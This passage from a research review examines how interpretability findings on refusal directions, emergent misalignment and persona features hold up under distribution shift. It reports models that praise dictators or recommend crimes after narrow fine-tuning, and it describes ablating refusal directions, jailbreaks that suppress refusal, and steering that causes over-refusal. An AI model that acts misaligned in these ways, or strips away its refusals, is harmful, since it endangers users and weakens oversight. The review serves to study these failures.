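The certified circuits were also smaller, and they clearly kept more of what is useful for recognising each class. But these scores don't measure how well a circuit describes the full network, because a faithful description would reproduce the network's mistakes. On ImageNet-A, the full network is right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, so they must disagree on at least 87% of the images, averaged over classes. The test also runs each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would get a perfect score for crocodiles.

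Repeating the search on the shifted images gives better evidence that certification finds stable circuits. The new circuits generally overlapped more with the originals when the researchers used certification, except on another set, ImageNet-O, where the overlap varied widely between classes. Repeated searches can therefore show that a circuit doesn't depend on a few examples, but researchers still have to compare the circuit with the whole network on the new inputs.

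### Causal conditions for generalisation

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that interpretability claims generalise reliably only when researchers have the right causal evidence and know which explanations it rules out. They sort evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels, and illustrate them with a model that refuses some requests.

| Level | Question | What a positive answer supports |
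|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations accompany refusals? | An analyst can predict refusals from these activations |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change works on average on the prompts tested |
| Counterfactual | Would changing them have made the model refuse this particular prompt? | The change would have worked on that run |

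None of these answers shows that the same change will work on a new kind of prompt. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as being at a higher level than the evidence supported. This is only weak evidence that researchers overclaim, because the study assigned levels to common verbs. It counted "encodes" as potentially counterfactual, although an author may mean only that a probe can read the property.

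Counterfactual claims about activations are easy to check in an open network, because a researcher can run the same prompt twice with identical weights and change one activation the second time. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims especially hard to verify, which is true in medicine, where nobody can give the same patient both a drug and a placebo at the same moment. In a network, it is harder to know that the changed activations correspond to "refusal" and to nothing else.

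Their other requirement is identifiability, which means that every explanation compatible with the evidence gives the same answer. Their example is a pair of iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no experiment on that data can show which of the two a feature represents. Two explanations can then agree on every old input but disagree on a new input that separates sentiment from topic.

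To say when a finding will transfer, Joshi and colleagues turn to the theory of transportability, which specifies when researchers can carry a causal effect over from one population to another. In a simple case, inputs fall into types $z$, and an intervention works on a share $R(z)$ of each type. If those shares stay the same and only the mix of types changes, the new success rate is

$$\sum_z R(z)\,Q(z)$$

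where $Q(z)$ is the share of new inputs of type $z$. Suppose an intervention works on 90% of short prompts and 20% of long ones. If 80% of the old prompts were short, it worked on 76% of them overall. If only 20% of the new ones are short, it should work on 34%. Researchers can calculate this without repeating the experiment, provided that they have tested both types and that length is the only relevant difference.

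The theory makes the assumptions explicit, but it doesn't supply the types. The handmade network passes every causal test on inputs of 0 and 1, but those tests don't show that the ratio of the gaps will matter. Ablation is also a causal method, and in the bracket classifiers its effects on familiar sequences did little to predict its effects on new ones. Causal experiments are therefore not enough by themselves. They aren't always necessary for prediction either, since attention patterns predicted the nesting rule. Causal experiments are most useful when they show what an answer depends on, because researchers can then check whether that has changed.

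Joshi and colleagues discuss a more pragmatic 2025 proposal by Nanda and colleagues to judge interpretability methods by their success on well-chosen test tasks that stand in for an ultimate goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the task but fail at the goal. The reply is right when real use can include inputs that the test task lacks. But if the test task and real use draw on the same inputs with the same probabilities, $r$ is 1, and the failure rate measured on the task also applies to real use, even if nobody knows the mechanism.

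## Features and directions in language models under distribution shift

Claims about a model's traits are especially sensitive to the choice of inputs, because researchers measure a trait by averaging over prompts. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but 6% of the time on a set of 48, as Nadaf notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

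### Averages over prompts

Let $q(p)$ be the share of the test that consists of prompt $p$, and $b(p)$ the probability that the model shows the behaviour on that prompt. The measured rate is

$$B=\sum_p q(p)\,b(p)$$

This is a sum over prompts, not weights. If every prompt starts a new conversation, the prompts don't interact, and reordering or regrouping them makes no difference, so by Wimsatt's conditions the sum is an aggregate of the model's responses. But each $b(p)$ depends on how the weights are arranged, as computing XOR does. Calling refusal "just an average" can therefore be correct without reducing it to a statistic of the weights.

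*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark that scores eight misaligned behaviours separately, cites evidence that the misalignment rate changes substantially when researchers rescore the same outputs with a different judge or threshold.

Researchers use averages to find directions for traits, too. Let $H$ be a set of prompts that bring out a trait, $N$ a set that do not, and $x(p)$ the activation vector at a chosen layer and token. The difference of means is

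$$r=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p\in H}x(p)-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{p\in N}x(p)$$

Different mechanisms can give the same $r$. Suppose two networks each have a layer with two activations, and each refuses a request when the activations sum to more than 1. Harmless requests give (0, 0) in both. Network A has a single detector for harm, which produces (1, 1) for requests about either violence or fraud. Network B has separate detectors and produces (2, 0) for violence and (0, 2) for fraud. If half the harmful prompts are about violence and half are about fraud, $r$ is (1, 1) in both networks.

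The usual interventions don't separate them either. Adding (1, 1) to a harmless request makes both networks refuse it. Ablating the direction, which here means removing the part of the activations that lies along it, turns (2, 0) into (1, −1). The sum is then zero, so network B stops refusing, as does network A. The difference appears only when researchers vary the prompts:

| | Network A | Network B |
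|---|---|---|
| Direction found from violent requests | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Direction found from fraud requests | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Harmless request, violence direction added | Refuses | Refuses |
| Fraud request, violence direction ablated | Complies | Refuses |

### One refusal direction or several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to find a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but refused less often when the researchers ablated the direction at every layer. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests; for example, one refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

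This is strong evidence that the direction affects refusal on requests like these. It doesn't show that refusal is a single variable, since network B would pass the same tests. The two sets of instructions also differ in two ways, because models both represent one set as harmful and refuse it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues separated these properties, finding one direction for harmfulness at the instruction and another for refusal just after it. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

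In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) identified several more directions that control refusal independently, as well as "cones" in which every positive mixture of a few basic directions also controls refusal.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, widened the range of prompts to 11 sets that models decline for different reasons, including hate speech, incomplete questions, requests for things a model cannot do, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between the directions for these sets was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles.

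Yet adding any of these directions at the chosen strength made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. The refusals differed mostly in style. One direction led to refusals emphasizing that the model isn't human, and another to short expressions of confusion. When the model refuses almost everything, similar refusal rates are weak evidence that the directions act on a shared refusal mechanism, but the researchers saw much the same trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals at lower strengths.

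Ablation gave a different picture. Joad and colleagues measured how many harmful requests a model stopped refusing when they removed one direction:

| Model | Directions from one set of prompts | Direction from a mixture of all 11 sets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.9–73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1–39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0–14.1% | 81.1% |

Network B behaves the same way. Any of its directions can cause a refusal, but only the direction from mixed prompts removes both kinds of refusal. Arditi and colleagues took their harmful instructions from four datasets, which may partly explain why their single direction worked so widely.

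Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a small core of features common to all types of refusal and a larger number tied to one or a few, such as legal disclaimers. One variable therefore describes fairly well whether a model refuses when someone steers it, but several are needed to explain what triggered a refusal and to predict which refusals will survive an ablation.

### Personas after narrow fine-tuning

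Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and compared the model's activations on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning on incorrect advice. They steered the model with each of 1,000 features that had become more active, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most. The strongest was active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it "toxic persona". Several others were active on sarcasm. Adding the toxic-persona direction to the original model produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed such answers.

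Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice. Those characters also misbehave in other ways, so the model does too.

However, their results don't support the idea that a single "evil" variable explains the misbehaviour. Different fine-tuning data led to different patterns of misbehaviour, and no feature reproduced the whole pattern of any fine-tuned model. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors.

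Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models. After fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. The researchers chose about 30 features per model whose descriptions seemed relevant, and a fifth of these could cause misalignment on their own. Randomly chosen features almost never did, so strong steering alone does not explain the effect.

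One feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the misalignment rate to 62%, far more than fine-tuning did. This shows what the feature can cause, but not how much of the fine-tuned models' behaviour it explains. In Gemma 2, the three strongest features led to different kinds of answer to the same prompt: fantasies of being worshipped by the whole world, strict rules about gender, and calls for mass mobilisation. In Qwen and Gemma 2, suppressing the feature that caused the most misalignment did not consistently restore good behaviour across the three kinds of advice.

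A persona can also change without fine-tuning. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links a chat model's default character to a direction in its activations, and reports that the model can drift from that character during some natural conversations. The weights don't change during a conversation, so a claim about a model's persona has to specify the conversation as well as the model.

### Do misaligned models share a direction?

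Soligo and colleagues (2025) extracted a difference-of-means direction from each of several models that had become misaligned after training on different datasets. The cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8, which suggested a common direction for misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tried a wider range of data, including the same content in a different format, such as medical advice rewritten as computer code.

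| Model | Fine-tuning data compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice, risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice, unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice, medical advice as code | 0.46 |

Li and colleagues also took the direction from the Olmo model trained on insecure code and ablated it in the one trained on medical advice, which raised misalignment instead of lowering it. So a direction that controls a trait in one model can have the opposite effect in another model fine-tuned from the same original.

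They propose that misalignment spreads to prompts that the original model represents as similar to the fine-tuning data. To test this, they used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 prompts was from the average of the fine-tuning prompts. They sorted the prompts by distance into groups of up to 20. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between a group's distance and how evil a judge found the answers averaged −0.73 for the fine-tuned models and −0.07 for the original models.

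The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any one prompt, because the researchers averaged scores within groups and reported the best layer for each combination. For three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more opportunity to say something harmful. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that activations from before fine-tuning predict how misaligned a model will later be on particular prompts. An overall misalignment rate doesn't show these differences between prompts.

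Li and colleagues reject the idea that fine-tuning switches the model to an evil persona, because models prompted to be evil show no such relationship with distance. They also doubt explanations based on directions alone, such as the "persona vectors" of Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). Chen and colleagues computed such a vector by subtracting a model's activations under a kind system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) from its activations under an evil one. They found that narrow fine-tuning moved models along these vectors, and took this shift to explain emergent misalignment.

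Nadaf makes the strongest case for a shared structure, using Qwen2.5-14B. Before any fine-tuning, the model read identical responses under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Subtracting the activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains, including code. These subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. When Nadaf removed the shared subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to the original model raised them to as much as 45.4%.

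Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. But removing the persona subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data (giving bad advice), which may be why it stayed well behaved.

Nadaf's results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues. Nadaf compared how a single model represents reckless and cautious speakers in different domains, whereas Li and colleagues compared models after different kinds of fine-tuning. Different training data could shift a model in different directions within a shared subspace. Since the subspace has several dimensions, it doesn't support a one-variable account either. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), however, reports only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment, and finds that misalignment appeared easy to reverse largely because of the length of the responses in the training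 data.

Nadaf also tried to remove the trait through the weights. Removing the subspace from the weight updates during fine-tuning left the rate of misaligned answers almost unchanged, at 26.6% compared with 26.7%. Three ways of editing the weights afterwards also failed. After the most precise edit, about 97% of the pattern formed again inside the subspace that the edit had cleared. The weights still determine the trait on any given prompt, but in this model, finding the trait in the activations was not enough to find a weight edit that would remove it.

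### Predicting mistakes from causal variables

It is easier to check whether an answer is correct than whether it is malicious. Huang and colleagues compared how well causal features and other signals predict whether an answer is correct when inputs change. They tested Llama 3 8B on five tasks and changed the prompts in ten ways, such as adding typos, switching language or inserting distracting text. The logic of each task stayed the same, but the model made more mistakes. Half the questions in each test set were ones the model got right, and guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

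The main method, counterfactual simulation, requires an algorithm that earlier work has located in the model. In the task of completing "Tom threw the ball to", the algorithm has a variable for whether the answer is the first or second person introduced. Suppose the model answers an unfamiliar prompt with the second name. The researchers copy the variable's value from that run into runs on familiar prompts. If the model consistently gives the second name in those runs too, they predict that its original answer was right. Otherwise, the model probably reached its answer in some other way, and they predict a mistake.

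They compared this with the model's confidence in its answer and with an ordinary probe, trained to recognise correct answers from the activations at the last token of the prompt. Each cell below gives the AUROC on familiar inputs and then on changed ones:

| Task and change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? Different currency format | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
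| Who received the object? Different language | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, reworded | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

The ordinary probe was the best of the three methods on familiar questions about prices, but counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes. Nobody could therefore have chosen the most robust method from the scores on familiar questions alone.

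The choice of feature is only part of the explanation. When the researchers trained an ordinary probe on the causal variables in the price task, it scored 0.69 with the new currency format, which is better than 0.63 but much worse than the 0.86 they got by intervening. Some representations in early layers had a strong causal effect on the answer in swaps but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly even when it goes on to answer incorrectly.

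The method also works only for tasks whose algorithm someone knows. Researchers know little about how the model handles the multiple-choice exam beyond the format that all the questions share, and causal features had no advantage on familiar exam questions. Researchers have no comparable algorithm for honesty or malice.

### Feature dictionaries on unfamiliar text

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary of directions from activations on particular data. Suppose those activations all lie along (1, 0), and the dictionary contains only that direction. If activations on new text lie along (0.8, 0.6), the dictionary can reproduce only the first coordinate. It misses 36% of their squared length, even though the model's weights have not changed.

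In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) try to correct this without retraining. They rotate the dictionary towards the directions in which the new activations are largest, then refit it to those activations. The part of the autoencoder that determines which features are active stays fixed. The procedure needs about 2,000 activation vectors from the new text and takes less than three seconds on the two smaller models they tested.

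One of their measures is how much a model's prediction error changes when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the original activations. The first three rows below are for transcoders, and the last is for a sparse autoencoder.

| Model and new text | Original dictionary | Adapted dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, financial filings | 0.0201 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-2 small, prompts that induce hallucination | 0.0473 | 0.0014 |
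| Pythia-1.4B, web text newer than the model's training data | 0.0278 | 0.0269 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompts that induce hallucination | 0.0652 | 0.0602 |

Adaptation helped GPT-2 a great deal and the larger models much less. Better alignment didn't always help. On the hallucination prompts, rotating GPT-2's dictionary without refitting it removed all the measured misalignment, but deleting the 32 most important features then affected the model's output less than it had before the rotation. This suggests that those features captured less of what the model was using.

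Adaptation may also make old labels unreliable. The same features are active on the same inputs, but each now adds a different direction to the reconstruction. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the features' meanings and causal effects can change as a result. Someone who had labelled a feature "nationality" would need to recheck the label.

An autoencoder's features may not be useful for detection even if they reconstruct activations well. Lim and colleagues note that Google DeepMind gave autoencoders lower priority because of disappointing results, including some on unfamiliar inputs, where features did worse than baselines that use the whole activation vector. A probe on the whole vector can use information that the features leave out.

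Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a related failure in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. They say Kissane and colleagues found in 2024 that a refusal feature identified on chat-formatted text did not generalise to ordinary web text from the same model. Lee and colleagues add that an autoencoder may learn a single feature for two properties that always occur together in its training data, such as a profession and a gender.

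Averages can hide variation in the effects of steering, as they can in measurements of a trait. Lee and colleagues cite work by Tan and colleagues in which the effect of steering varied widely between inputs. For example, if a vector raises the logit for refusing by 4 on 60% of prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other 40%, its average effect is +2. Reporting only that average would hide the prompts on which the vector makes refusal less likely.

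### From text to images

Some features transfer much further than these results suggest. Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet by training on text, and the ones for brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure were also active on relevant pictures, as was the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Other features were active on both concrete examples and abstract discussion of a concept, including one that was active on code with security flaws and on text about such flaws.

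The autoencoder was trained only on text, but Claude 3 Sonnet also accepts images. If the model already represents a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge and the bridge's name along a similar direction, an autoencoder that learned that direction from text will respond to both. Whether a feature still works therefore depends on how the network represents the new inputs. A feature can survive a large change in inputs, yet be greatly affected by one that looks small to a person, such as rewriting medical advice as code.

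These examples show that wide transfer is possible, not that it is typical. Templeton and colleagues chose the four features partly because they were easy to interpret, and say these features are not representative.

### Which findings survive

None of these studies directly compares causal evidence, breadth of data and level of description as predictors of which findings will transfer. The results for correct answers favour causal evidence, but such evidence did not guarantee transfer for refusal or misalignment. Researchers had used directions for both traits to change models' behaviour, but the directions failed to transfer when other researchers tried different kinds of request or fine-tuning data.

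As with the bracket classifiers, a feature can predict behaviour without being a known cause of it. Li and colleagues paraphrased prompts and added random tokens, then tried to predict how this would change the misalignment of the answers. The supposedly shared misalignment direction did not predict the changes reliably. They predicted them better with a direction fitted to the original model's activations and the fine-tuned model's scores on other prompts, though they hadn't selected this direction for its causal effect.

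Varied data matters most when the variation affects the network's computation. Mixing 11 kinds of request produced a much better direction for removing refusals than any single kind did. By contrast, the Golden Gate Bridge feature transferred to images without such variety.

General descriptions tend to hold across more models than specific ones. The claim that training on bad advice strengthens features for unpleasant characters held in GPT-4o and four open models, while the claim that a particular direction removes misalignment did not hold across two versions of Olmo. But the general claim predicts less, because knowing that such a feature has become stronger isn't enough to predict whether the model will recommend crimes or get facts wrong. A stronger feature can still be a useful warning. In GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only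 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test.

Causal evidence is probably the best predictor of transfer when researchers know which variables a task requires, as they do for the task with names. Nobody knows those variables for refusal or misalignment. There, the variety of prompts and training data has predicted transfer better, because each new kind of prompt or data has exposed differences that earlier averages hid.
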